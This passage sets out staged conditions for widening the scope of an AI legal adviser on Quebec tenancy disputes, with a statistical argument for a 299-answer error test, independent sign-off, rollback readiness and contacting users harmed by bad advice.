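| Other tenancy disputes in Quebec | Housing lawyers find no serious errors in 299 new answers; forecasts fit later tribunal decisions | A serious error, or a change in the law or the model, until new tests succeed |
| Questions in the user's own words | The adviser picks out the legal facts in real letters; few missed or needlessly refused questions | A rise in either kind of mistake |
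| Moral considerations without a verdict | It notices relevant facts better than a general model; landlords and tenants both find the replies fair | Replies that regularly favour one side, or users who treat them as rulings |
| Moral verdicts on a few types of case | Independent judges, including tenants and landlords, agree on new cases; the adviser leaves other cases open | A strong objection from the people affected, or disagreement in a repeat test |
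| Facts and arguments about rent caps | Economists check the facts; people with different views check the arguments; a body other than the tribunal runs the service | Outdated evidence, a persistent slant, or use in a campaign |

A serious error here means one that could cause someone to lose a home or a valid claim. If 1% of all answers contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. Finding none in 299 answers would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is under 1%. The operator might want a stricter limit, since even a 1% rate would mean 200 serious errors in 20,000 uses.

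The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users ask. It also works only where lawyers can agree on what counts as an error, so the later rows need other kinds of evidence, such as the third row's comparison with a general model.

The table has no row for recommending whether to cap rents, because more accurate answers would not give the operator the standing to make that choice.

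Someone other than the team that built the adviser should decide whether it has met each condition, because the team will want to widen the adviser's field. The operator should also keep the narrower version ready to run, so it can reverse a change within hours. After a reversal, the operator needs a way to contact people who have acted on bad advice, because a tenant who has moved out will not benefit from a correction on a website she no longer visits.
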